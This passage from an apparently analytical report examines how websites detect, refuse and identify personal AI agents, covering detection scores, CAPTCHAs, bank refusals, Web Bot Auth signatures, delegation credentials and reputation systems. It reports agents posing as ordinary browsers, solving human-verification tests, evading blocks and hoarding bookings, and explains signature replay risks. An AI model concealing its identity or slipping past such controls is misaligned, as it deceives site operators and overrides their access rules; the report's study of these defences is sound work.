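A blocklist misses any agent whose name the site owner doesn't know. An allowlist refuses every agent not on it, including honest newcomers. When the publisher People Inc. switched to an allowlist, the number of names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Search Engine Journal. Neither list catches agents such as Muse and Instinct, which give the name of an ordinary browser. Signed requests make a name hard to fake, but they don't help against an agent that gives no name of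 its own.

### Behavioural scores

When a visitor does not give a useful name, detection software estimates how likely it is to be automated. It bases this estimate on the network the request came from, the browser's technical traces (its "fingerprint"), and the pattern of clicks and requests. The site sets a threshold and refuses or challenges visitors who score above it. No single signal is conclusive. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests by hand, only 38 came from hosting providers, so a rule against data-centre addresses would have missed most of them.

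An agent's behaviour is more revealing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research showing that software can distinguish browsing agents from people by how they act, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a framework for attributing a session to a particular agent. But recognising an agent doesn't show that it is defecting, so better recognition alone doesn't give users a reason to choose a cooperative agent.

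Errors also fall heavily on customers because they are so numerous. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 sessions a day, of which 9,700 are people, 200 are customers' agents and 100 are resellers' bots. Its software flags 90 per cent of all automation and 1 per cent of people. It stops 90 resellers' bots, 180 customers' agents and 97 people, so about three-quarters of the sessions it refuses come from customers. The shop can raise the threshold for flagging a session and let more resellers in, or lower it and lose more customers. Brent Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, describes the same trade-off.

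These numbers are invented, and independent measurements for personal agents are scarce. A site that refuses a session seldom learns whether a customer was behind it. Akamai concedes that, without some form of authentication, legitimate agents may fall into the same "bad" or "unverified" category as scrapers and fraud bots.

### Human-verification challenges

A site can send visitors it is unsure about a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. It admits those that pass and refuses or retests those that fail. Kim and colleagues note that these tests annoy people and that recent AI solves them easily. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites evidence that challenges do not reliably stop browsing agents. According to Engadget, Google acknowledges that people using shared VPN services can also trigger the tests.

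The test also checks that a person is present, which a cooperative agent can't honestly claim, because its user delegated the errand so that she wouldn't have to be there. An agent that respects the challenge stops and hands the task back to her. Users will tend to prefer an agent that passes itself off as a person, because it finishes the job.

Engadget reports that Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, has checkout tools that let an agent fill in the details and submit an order once the buyer confirms it. The tools return control to the buyer for any authentication step. These interruptions establish that the buyer wants the purchase, so an agent loses nothing by identifying itself as an agent.

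### Account limits and bans

An account links activity to a customer, whatever name the software gives. The site can count bookings, requests or transfers and cap them, or suspend or close the account. Such rules can target conduct directly. For example, a limit of one table per diner applies equally to a person and her agent, so the platform doesn't need to know which of them booked.

Account rules mostly err by misidentifying who was responsible for an action. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that an agent using a customer's password has the customer's permissions and that the bank's systems can't tell the two apart. If the agent makes a transfer she didn't ask for, the transfer is recorded as hers. Maynard observes that better detection may not solve this, because the customer did hand over her password and nothing in the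 request reveals what she wanted. Account rules also don't apply to pages that don't require a login.

### Cloudflare's categories

Many sites leave these decisions to a company that filters traffic for them. Cloudflare is one of the largest, and in July 2026 it began sorting AI traffic by purpose. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, define three categories that every customer can allow or block:

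- **Search** collects or indexes a site's content in order to answer questions about it later.
- **Agent** acts on a person's behalf, usually in real time. It includes ChatGPT-User and models that drive a browser.
- **Training** takes content to train or fine-tune a model.

Since 15 September, Cloudflare has by default blocked Agent and Training traffic, but allowed Search, on pages with advertisements on domains new to its service. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement is a sign the owner wanted a person to see the page, and that search is the use most likely to send people back. Owners can change the setting. A crawler with several purposes gets a label for each, and the most restrictive rule applies. An owner who blocks Training therefore also blocks Googlebot, unless they opt out of that change.

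Under these defaults, an agent looking for a restaurant may be blocked from an ad-funded review site but allowed onto the restaurant's own page. The defaults reflect how a page makes money. They treat an agent that sends few requests and makes honest bookings the same as a badly behaved one, because both get the same label. Cloudflare also tracks checkout actions under a separate label, Transact, which the defaults don't mention.

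### The refusals of autumn 2026

Meta launched its AI assistant Muse on 8 September. Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store, Meta refused, and Amazon blocked the agent on 20 September, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use.

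Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon also objected that an undisclosed third party could see customers' account pages and purchase histories. Meta had said that Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them, which partly addresses the concern about credentials but not the complaint about identification. Amazon says its own feature for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

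Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a declaration, so sites can detect some agents that don't identify themselves. But declaring itself probably would not have got Muse in, because Amazon had asked Meta to exclude the store altogether.

The banks followed in October. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned on an earnings call of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, according to Cybernews's *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Other banks announced their own measures within days. National Law Review and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describe what each bank restricts.

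| Bank | What it refuses | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase (13 October) | Agents that log in with a customer's password | Reading balances through services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup (16 October) | Agents that log in or transact | Limited reading through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab (16 October) | Unauthorised agents, including those that try to move money | Read-only connections, in development |
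| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to accounts | Wants a human involved when money leaves |
| Wells Fargo (terms effective 24 November) | Nothing outright, but it may end access at any time | Agents at the customer's own risk |

Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and a similar JPMorgan rule takes effect in January 2027. These rules make customers bear the cost of their agents' mistakes, which gives them a reason to choose a careful agent even if the bank never detects the agent. But the rules protect the bank, and customers lose nothing under them if their agents harm somebody else.

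The known scale was small. Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked ten to twenty attempts a week, though this leaves out any that Schwab didn't recognise. The reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The banks seem to have acted mostly because of what agents might do, and they also had low-interest deposits to protect.

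In other cases it is harder to tell whether a company refuses agents deliberately or just doesn't support them. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which retells a report in The Verge, says that Yelp admits agents only under a paid data licence and that Delta does not let them book flights. According to Engadget, Delta said only that it has no integration for third-party booking agents, and did not confirm that it blocks any in particular.

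Walmart and Zillow have both blocked agents they meant to allow. Walmart had agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its human-verification checks stopped the agent. Zillow admitted that its anti-scraping defences sometimes block agents it permits. Engadget doesn't report how often either happens. Users also complained that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, but users can't easily tell whether an agent has been banned or has malfunctioned.

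### How refusal can penalise honesty

A site that blocks declared agents and fails to notice silent ones gives users a reason to prefer silence. Let a be the share of errands that a declared agent completes on a site, and s the share of silent agents' errands that the site stops. If a refusal costs the user only the failed errand, declaring is at least as good for her when

a ≥ 1 − s

If a site stops one in five silent agents, a declared agent has to complete at least 80 per cent of its errands to do as well as a silent one. If the site refuses all declared agents, they complete none, and staying silent is the better choice unless the site catches every silent agent.

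A site can change this by punishing concealment. Suppose an errand is worth v to the user, and being caught with a silent agent costs her a further L. The condition becomes

a ≥ 1 − s·(1 + L/v)

If an errand is worth $10 to a customer and future use of their account is worth $90, the site can deter undeclared agents by closing the accounts of customers it catches using them. Using an undeclared agent stops being worthwhile once the site catches one in ten, even if the site refuses every declared agent. But the site would then be closing the accounts of paying customers, most of them ordinary people running errands. Customers would also learn to use no agent at all, because the site would refuse even a cooperative agent that declared itself.

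Some operators' agents are already easier for websites to refuse than others. A line in robots.txt that names Claude-User should keep it out, because Anthropic promises to obey the file. A line that names xAI's fetcher doesn't keep it out, and a server that filters by declared name can't distinguish it from a person using a browser. A site that relies on these methods therefore blocks Anthropic's customers while still serving xAI's.

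According to Maynard, OpenAI's agent Dots signs its requests when it runs in OpenAI's cloud but not when it works through the customer's own computer, and OpenAI suggests using the computer to customers whose cloud agent a website has blocked. Blocking the signed version therefore moves some customers to the version that the site can't identify.

Sites can't easily refuse an established search company that uses one bot for both search and training. Lee and Becker argue that this advantage has a similar effect among crawlers, because it encourages newcomers to be evasive. Cloudflare's default may also encourage personal agents to be evasive, since it only applies to those that Cloudflare recognises.

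Until recently, few shops refused AI bots. Akamai's report of July 2026, which Maynard cites, found that commerce companies monitored more than 90 per cent of AI bot activity without restricting it and allowed about three-quarters of the rest. That leaves at most about 2.5 per cent facing any restriction. The data are from the second half of 2025, before Muse, so operators lost little by declaring their agents when many of them settled their policies. They lose more now that sites are acting on the declarations.

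### Deciding by action

Maynard argues that a site should decide which actions to allow agents rather than whether to admit them at all. He recommends that a business find out which agents already reach it, set separate rules for each part of the site, grant access through verification, and keep browsing open while the industry develops ways to establish agents' identity. An online shop would let any agent browse the catalogue, but it would examine logins and purchases more closely and allow an agent to do more if it could prove who had sent it. He accepts that refusing agents may be right for now when they try to log in or move money.

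This could reverse the incentive. An unverified agent could still read, but a verified one would complete more purchases. In the terms used above, *a* rises for verified agents at checkout while *s* stays high for silent ones. The shop would also lose fewer sales to rivals, since a customer whose agent it blocks will probably buy elsewhere.

Some of the banks' measures already distinguish between actions by letting agents read balances but not move money. Maynard thinks read-only access postpones the decision. An agent can act elsewhere on what it reads, and many useful actions, such as rescheduling an appointment or changing an address, are neither reading nor payment.

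Akamai sells the products that would carry out this advice, and Maynard offers no measurements from shops that have followed it. Even a site that lets everyone browse needs to limit request rates, since Instinct was only browsing when it kept checking Resy for tables. An ad-funded page has no checkout where it could reward a verified agent, which may be why Cloudflare blocks by default the browsing that Akamai would allow.

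The advice also depends on sites being able to verify agents in a way that others can't imitate. Sites today mostly recognise an agent by its usual pattern of headers and behaviour. Maynard warns that a site that exempts agents based on such a pattern also exempts anything that copies it, and resellers' bots have the strongest reason to copy a shopping agent that sites welcome.

Even reliable verification shows only who sent an agent. If a booking platform admits every verified agent and never withdraws access, an agent that holds three tables does as well as it did before verification, and its user has no reason to switch to one that holds a single table.

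## Proving which operator and which user an agent acts for

A site that wants to treat one company's agents differently from another's needs identification that impostors can't copy. Web Bot Auth provides this by having operators sign the requests their agents send. The signature identifies the operator but not the user, so several other schemes are meant to establish which person an agent acts for, some without revealing that person's name.

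### How an operator signs a request

Meunier and Major (2026) set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. They find fault with three older ways of identifying a bot. Anyone can copy a browser name. A rented cloud server's network address belongs to the cloud company, so a site can learn little from it about who is renting the server. Secret passwords would require an operator to make a separate arrangement with every site on the web.

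Web Bot Auth needs no prior arrangement. It uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The operator keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

Suppose a user asks her agent to look for a table on Friday. The agent's request to the booking site involves these steps:

1. The operator has already published its public key in a directory, a file at a standard location on its own web domain. The entry can include the dates between which the key is valid.
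2. The agent prepares an ordinary request for the page that lists Friday's tables. It adds a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the address of the directory.
3. The agent signs the booking site's domain name and the Signature-Agent entry, together with the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature. Two more headers carry the signature and the list of what it covers.
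4. The site reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The site finds the key that matches the identifier and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered a signed part of the request or used a different private key.
6. If the check succeeds, the site attributes the request to the directory's address. It can then admit, slow down or block everything from that address.

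Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three hours. Until a signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse the signature at the same site. If it covers only the site's domain name, they can also attach it to a different request, so a signature made for a request to view tables would also validate a request to book one.

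An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and the type of request. A booking form usually sends details such as the date and party size in the body of the request, so to protect them the agent must also sign a digest, a short code computed from the body. Meunier and Major leave these protections optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages. But personal agents also book and buy, and forging those requests would do the most harm.

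The draft also requires a site to look up the directory and the key together, to guard against an attacker framing another operator. Otherwise an attacker could get the site to fetch a key from his own directory, then sign with that key while naming a competitor's directory. The site would blame the competitor, which would have no way to notice.

A stolen key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The operator can delete the key from its directory, but sites keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day.

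### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a private key that matches a public key in the directory signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the directory is on a well-known company's domain, a site can reasonably connect the signature with that company. If the domain is unfamiliar, the site learns only that the same party has come back. An operator can abandon its address and start again with another.

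Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI applications, says that Web Bot Auth will allow it to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. But a signature proves only that Browserbase made the assertion. A site still has to judge how much Browserbase knows about its customers and what it stands to lose by being wrong about them.

A signature doesn't show the user's consent either. Two companies, such as an agent's operator and the company that runs its browser, can sign the same request, and one signature can cover the other. According to Meunier and Major, this is evidence that both companies contributed to the request, but not that either authorised the other or that the user authorised them.

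Cloudflare also judges bots by their conduct. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* defines a "Verified" bot as one that declares itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. In October 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would keep checking whether these bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site warns them that they have sent too many requests (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). These checks would catch an agent like Instinct if it ignored such warnings. But an agent could hold tables at three restaurants and pass both checks, so booking sites still have to look for hoarding themselves.

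### Who signs

The specification is still a draft. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group published the current version on 1 September 2026, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, intend it to become a formal standard.

Several large companies have started signing anyway. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare itself. The list doesn't show how much agent traffic is signed, though. OpenAI's Dots signs only some of its requests, and Instinct signs none.

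Most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major warn that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. The sender could be a person using an ordinary browser. Their draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently or give them grounds to do so.

An operator therefore benefits from signing its agents' requests only where sites choose to treat signed requests better. Signing also carries a risk, because a site that can attribute every request to the operator can add up the misconduct of all the operator's agents. This risk is smaller for an operator whose agents mostly cooperate than for one whose agents hoard, so signing ought to appeal more to the cooperative operator. But even that operator will have some users who hoard, and a site may block all of the operator's users because of them.

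### Thousands of users behind one key

Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of this risk, in which a human assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If one client tries to guess passwords at a bank through Ezra, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

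A site that receives an operator's key is in the same position as the bank, but with thousands of clients instead of four. The protocol encourages this, because Meunier and Major advise against keys that represent individual people, which sites could use to track them.

The problem is less serious when the agent logs in to the user's own account. Resy could close the investor's account without affecting anyone else who used Instinct. But if an agent browses, books as a guest or opens new accounts, the site may be able to penalise only the operator.

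Suppose an operator has 10,000 users on a booking site, and 200 of them hoard tables. Each month the site has a one in ten chance of catching each hoarder, so it catches 20 on average. It can't tell the operator's users apart, so it permanently blocks the operator's key if it catches 30 in the same month. The chance of that in any month is about 1.6 per cent, and one more hoarder raises it to about 1.7 per cent.

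With the earlier values for access ($10 a period and d = 0.9), that small increase deters her only if hoarding is worth less than about eight cents to her. The 9,800 users who cooperate face nearly the same risk of losing access as she does. If the site could ban her alone, with the same one-in-ten chance of catching her, it could deter her even if hoarding were worth up to $9 to her.

The increase matters much more to the operator. If losing the site would cost the operator $500,000 in future business, one more hoarder adds about $540 a month to its expected losses. If she pays $20 a month for the agent, the operator is better off dropping her as a customer than letting her hoard.

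Operators can also notice hoarding more easily than restaurants can, because their own agents make all the bookings. An operator can refuse to make overlapping bookings, or it can cancel the spares before Friday afternoon. This works only for bookings made through its own agent, so a user can still hoard by dividing her bookings among three operators' agents.

However, an operator that polices its users can drive them away. Bryan Becker, a product director at Cloudflare, warned that if rule-abiding agents don't get more access, people will use agents that ignore the rules. A site can counter this by also blocking lax operators' agents, but only if it can recognise them.

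An operator can also limit how many users one ban affects. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want to tell apart. An operator could put new customers under one key and long-standing customers under another, so that a new customer's hoarding wouldn't put long-standing customers at risk of a ban. Smaller groups would give each user a stronger incentive to behave, but sites would also learn more about her.

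### Delegation credentials

To penalise one user, a site needs evidence of whom the agent acts for. A delegation credential is a record, which the site can verify, that a particular user has authorised an agent to do particular things. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building such credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two systems that many sites already use. OAuth lets someone give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. OpenID Connect lets one service confirm to another who has logged in, as when a site offers a "Log in with Google" button. The proposal adds credentials that describe the agent, so users can restrict what it may do and others can trace its actions to whoever authorised them.

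*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three roles in this kind of scheme. An issuer signs a claim, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it before granting access. The paper's version relies on a blockchain and ties an agent's authority to a responsible person for a limited time.

For the Friday dinner, the issuer could be a service where the user has an account. It might issue a credential showing that she allows the agent with a certain key to book one table for two on Friday and pay a deposit of up to $20. The booking site would check the issuer's signature, confirm that the agent holds that key, and refuse a second table or a larger deposit. If she later denied making the booking, the site would have evidence that she authorised it.

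This protects the site in a dispute and protects the user from an agent that exceeds its instructions. It does not stop a user from hoarding reservations, because she can authorise a booking at each of three restaurants and each will receive a valid credential. But it lets a restaurant that discovers the hoarding penalise her without penalising everyone else who uses the same agent.

Users may not want narrow permissions, though. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare and its partner Tools for Humanity observe that agents typically ask for broad permissions and get them. They also suspect that consumers may prefer an agent with no limits to a restrictive one. A site that insisted on narrow credentials would risk losing those customers to competitors.

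Permission also becomes harder to trace when agents delegate tasks to other agents. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* raises the question of where human authority lies when actions pass through a chain of agents, platforms and tools. If a travel agent passes a dinner booking to a specialist restaurant agent, the restaurant needs evidence that the user allowed this and that nobody along the way changed the booking from one table to three.

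### Payments

Payment companies have their own reason to check who authorised a purchase, because they handle the dispute if the cardholder denies making it. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, approved agents sign their requests to merchants with the same kind of signature that Web Bot Auth uses. The signed message can include whether the agent intends to browse or pay, and information that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer.

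Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, records the user's permission in signed "mandates". If she is present, she approves a specific basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs instructions in advance on what it may buy and how much it may spend. The merchant and the payment company can then check the purchase against her instructions.

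These schemes connect an agent with a card or account, which is harder to replace than a browser session. They can't do this for a free restaurant reservation, because there is no payment. A mandate also shows only that the user approved a purchase, and a reseller whose agent buys forty concert tickets will have approved all of them.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which supplies the identity credential World ID, proposed a broader framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide their users from websites. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the proposal rests on the principle that users and websites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when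 an intermediary comes between them.

Intermediaries such as VPNs already hide users from websites, but a site can block a VPN and ask the visitor to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that sites will lose this option once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo points out that the company doesn't give the current share of agent traffic or say when it might overtake human traffic.

The framework defines four levels of identification, and each site would choose a level to suit the risk of the action.

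| Level | What the site can connect | What it can do about a hoarder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Requests from the same agent service | Restrict everyone who uses it |
| Session | Requests within one session | End that session |
| Account | One user's requests across sessions | Ban that user's identifier |
| Unique | One person's requests, whichever agent she uses | Ban the person |

Ending a session does little on its own, since an agent can open another, as Instinct did on the Indian Railways site. To penalise a user for longer than one visit, a site has to act at the account level or higher.

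At that level, the identifier can come from the operator or from a third party. If the operator issues it, the site has to trust a company that earns money from the user and could quietly give them a new identifier after a ban.

To prevent this, the framework requires operators to act against users whom sites report for abuse, much as email providers act on reports of spam. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators do this before it grants their agents verified status, though it has not said when.

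Sites can also make bad reports. A shop might report users whose agents compare its prices with a competitor's, and an operator that acted on every report would enforce the shop's unreasonable rule. Operators would need to check reports and let users dispute them.

As of November 2026, Cloudflare offers some customers early access to a feature that detects when a personal agent logs in or signs up. The site can then apply a rule to a hashed user ID, a code that stands for the agent's user. This lets the site restrict that user without blocking the agent for everyone else.

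Both companies would benefit if the framework succeeds. Cloudflare sells the tools that would enforce it, and World ID would qualify as a credential for the unique level. Sam Altman, who co-founded World, also runs OpenAI, whose Dots is one of the agents sites would need to identify. The partners have invited other companies into a coalition that would take well-defined problems to the IETF, but Rijo reports that its members have not been named.

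### Recognising a user without learning her name

A site can ban a hoarder without knowing who she is, as long as it can recognise her when she returns. A site-specific pseudonym is enough for that. Her device keeps a secret number and combines it with the site's name to compute the pseudonym. The pseudonym is the same each time she visits that site but different at every other site, and nobody can work out the secret number from it.

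A user could still pick a new secret after a ban. Personhood credentials, which Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, are meant to prevent this. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives her one. She can then prove to a site that her pseudonym comes from a valid credential without showing the credential itself. The site learns that she is a distinct person but not who she is, and the issuer doesn't learn where she used the credential.

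World's AgentKit toolkit applies a similar idea to agents. World says it will let sites confirm that a real, unique person is behind an agent without identifying that person, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. World argues that such proof is necessary because a few people used large numbers of agents to promote certain crypto tokens on Moltbook, an online forum for agents.

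AgentKit works alongside x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents make very small payments to websites. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that payments alone are not enough, because one operator can run many agents that each pay a little, and a site can't tell how many people are behind them. With AgentKit, one person can authorise several agents, and the site can see that they all belong to the same person.

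The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* reports that the company compares this to a power of attorney. The most secure version of World ID requires a scan of the user's iris. Sites can still block verified users they believe are acting in bad faith.

On a single booking platform, these credentials could work well against hoarding. The platform could limit each person to one table regardless of how many agents she sends, and a ban would still apply if she changed operators. But she could hold one table on Resy, another on OpenTable and a third on a restaurant's own site. She has a different pseudonym on each site to stop companies from tracking her, so the three sites can't use the pseudonyms to discover that one person holds all three tables, even if they share their records.

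The three sites could agree to count as one site and use a common pseudonym. This would expose the extra tables, but it would also let the sites combine whatever else they know about her.

### Anonymous credentials

Some credentials don't let a site recognise a returning user. With Privacy Pass, an existing standard, software passes a check, such as solving a challenge, and receives a batch of tokens from an issuer. It uses up one token each time it needs to prove that it passed. The site accepts tokens from issuers it trusts but can't link a token to any earlier visit. Cloudflare has accepted such tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mainly from privacy relay services, which hide a user's network address.

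The number of tokens limits how much a user can do, but a site can't reduce it after misconduct. If an agent receives 100 tokens and misbehaves on its second visit, nobody can cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop two replacements. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, an agent obtains one credential and can prove at each site that it hasn't used up its allowance there. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, it can prove its good history with a service without revealing which customer it represents.

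Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* notes that many sites already know the person behind a request from logins or past purchases, and that these sites can issue their own tokens. A booking platform might therefore give reliable diners credits that their agents use for visits. If it returned the credits after good visits and kept them after bad ones, users would lose future access for misconduct, even though the platform never learned which visits were theirs.

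This suits misconduct that a site notices during the visit, such as checking for tables too often. But hoarding only shows when the user cancels on Friday afternoon, so the platform would have to hold the credits until the dinner was over. That would also inconvenience diners who keep their bookings.

Cloudflare argues that an access-control system can have only two of the following three properties, which are decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked client can return under a new account. "Log in with" buttons provide accountability but reveal the user's activity to another company. Cloudflare thinks combining anonymity with accountability probably requires rules about who may issue credentials and what happens when an issuer does it badly.

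Anonymous credentials also can't hide what a user reveals in other ways. Network addresses, cookies, account details and the timing of requests can link one visit to another. An agent that logs in to the user's account identifies her to the site, even if it also carries an anonymous credential.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identifiers that follow a person from site to site would let companies combine records of what she buys, reads and books. Trusted Agent Delegation partly addresses this by reserving the unique level for high-risk actions. But sites would decide which actions are high-risk, and a shop has a reason to demand a unique identifier from every visitor even when it doesn't need one, because the identifiers provide valuable customer data as well as protection from abuse.

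Anonymous credentials reduce the tracking, but they can still shut people out. Cloudflare itself warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A site that now asks for proof that a visitor solved a challenge could later demand proof of a recent device or an Apple or Google account. People with old phones or less common software would then lose access, even if their agents behaved well.

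Cloudflare replies that sites already impose such barriers in worse forms. They block people on shared networks, tell them to try a different browser, or quietly collect technical traces that identify them. A request for a credential is visible, so the user's browser or agent can ask for her consent or refuse. Cloudflare also proposes testing any new method by whether people anywhere could still build their own device or browser, run any operating system, and use the web. If that becomes impossible because sites accept only certain manufacturers' devices, Cloudflare thinks the work should stop.

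Like any single credential, World ID is far from covering everyone. Tools for Humanity says World ID has more than 40 million users, or about one person in 200 worldwide. A booking site that accepted only World ID would turn away almost every cooperative agent along with the hoarders.

Sites could avoid this by accepting several issuers, including ones that don't rely on biometrics. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups for Trust* mentions the First Person Project, an effort to combine personhood credentials with credentials based on people's relationships, as an alternative to a global biometric database. Accepting more issuers excludes fewer honest users, but it also makes bans easier to escape, because each issuer can only check that a person doesn't already have one of its own credentials. If a site accepts three unconnected issuers, a determined user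 can get a credential from each, appear as three people and hold three tables.

New issuers may also struggle to win sites' trust. Cloudflare explains that sites can't link anonymous tokens to one another, so they can't report back on how well an issuer's checks worked. Sites are then likely to favour issuers they already know, which could leave a few companies in control of access.

If someone runs an agent on her own computer and signs its requests with her own key, every site she visits can recognise her, whereas a large operator's signature covers thousands of customers. If she doesn't sign, sites that expect signatures may refuse her agent even though it cooperates. An anonymous credential would suit her better, if sites accept one from an issuer that will serve her.

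## Reputation records and their manipulation

A restaurant that recognises a hoarder can refuse her next booking, but restaurants she hasn't visited won't know about her unless somebody tells them. Reputation systems are meant to share this information. They collect reports about a person, business or agent, weigh each one, and publish a score that others use to decide whom to deal with and on what terms. A score encourages cooperation only if it reflects real conduct, which depends largely on who can post reports and how the system combines them.

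### From reports to a score

The simplest score is an average, but a new guest whose only report is bad then gets the lowest possible score, even if the restaurant that reported her was mistaken or lying. A common remedy is to start everyone with some imaginary reports, half good and half bad, so that the first real report moves the score only a little. Statisticians call this starting point a prior.

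Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use this method in Cairn, a public service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have dealt with. If a group of restaurants used Cairn's formula to rate guests, it would work like this:

1. Every guest starts with one good point and one bad point.
2. A report contains a rating s, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a weight w of at most 1 for the strength of the evidence. It adds w·s good points and w·(1−s) bad points.
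3. The mean is the guest's good points divided by all her points.
4. Confidence is n/(n+3), where n is the number of points she has gained since the start.
5. The published score is confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

If one restaurant gives a new guest the worst rating at full weight, she has one good point and two bad ones, so her mean is 0.33. Her confidence is 0.25 because the score rests on a single report. Her published score is therefore 0.25 × 0.33 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for an unrated guest. The table shows what happens if the bad reports continue.

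| Worst ratings received | Mean | Confidence | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

This protects an honest guest from one false report, but it also protects a hoarder for a while. If restaurants refuse guests who score below 0.3, she can receive the lowest rating four times and still get a table. Replacing the 3 in the confidence formula with a smaller number would catch her sooner, but it would also make a single false report count for more.

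Cairn publishes the confidence next to the score because two guests with the same score can have very different records. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) make the same distinction in an economic model. They treat the level of a reputation and the amount of evidence behind it as separate assets, and assume that both attract business.

Old reports also count for less over time. In Cairn, the points gained since the start halve every three days. This suits a data service that breaks and is then repaired, but three days would be far too short for restaurant guests. Suppose a guest holds two spare tables every Friday and both restaurants give her the worst rating each time. By the following Friday, those ratings have only a fifth of their original weight. However many weeks she does this, she starts each Friday with a score of about 0.49, almost the same as a newcomer's.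 With a half-life of 90 days, her score would settle at about 0.06.

How quickly old reports should lose weight also depends on whether the record is about the user or the software. An operator can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and earlier reports would then be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. A user's habits probably change more slowly.

A single score can also mix up different kinds of conduct. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give the example of two agents competing for a security audit. One has completed 500 debugging jobs, while the other has completed only 50 but has also done 30 audits that experts checked. An overall score would favour the first agent, although debugging experience is weak evidence of auditing ability. They propose a separate record for each type of task, with more weight given to reports based on stricter checks. Nobody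 has tested their design, but the same reasoning applies to personal agents. An agent that always pays for its purchases may still hoard restaurant reservations, so a restaurant would want to see its booking record.

### What a good name is worth

A score affects behaviour only if a better one is worth something. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured this with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual eBay name and the other under a new one. Because the goods and the seller were the same, the difference in what buyers would pay, 8.1 per cent of the selling price, could be attributed to the name.

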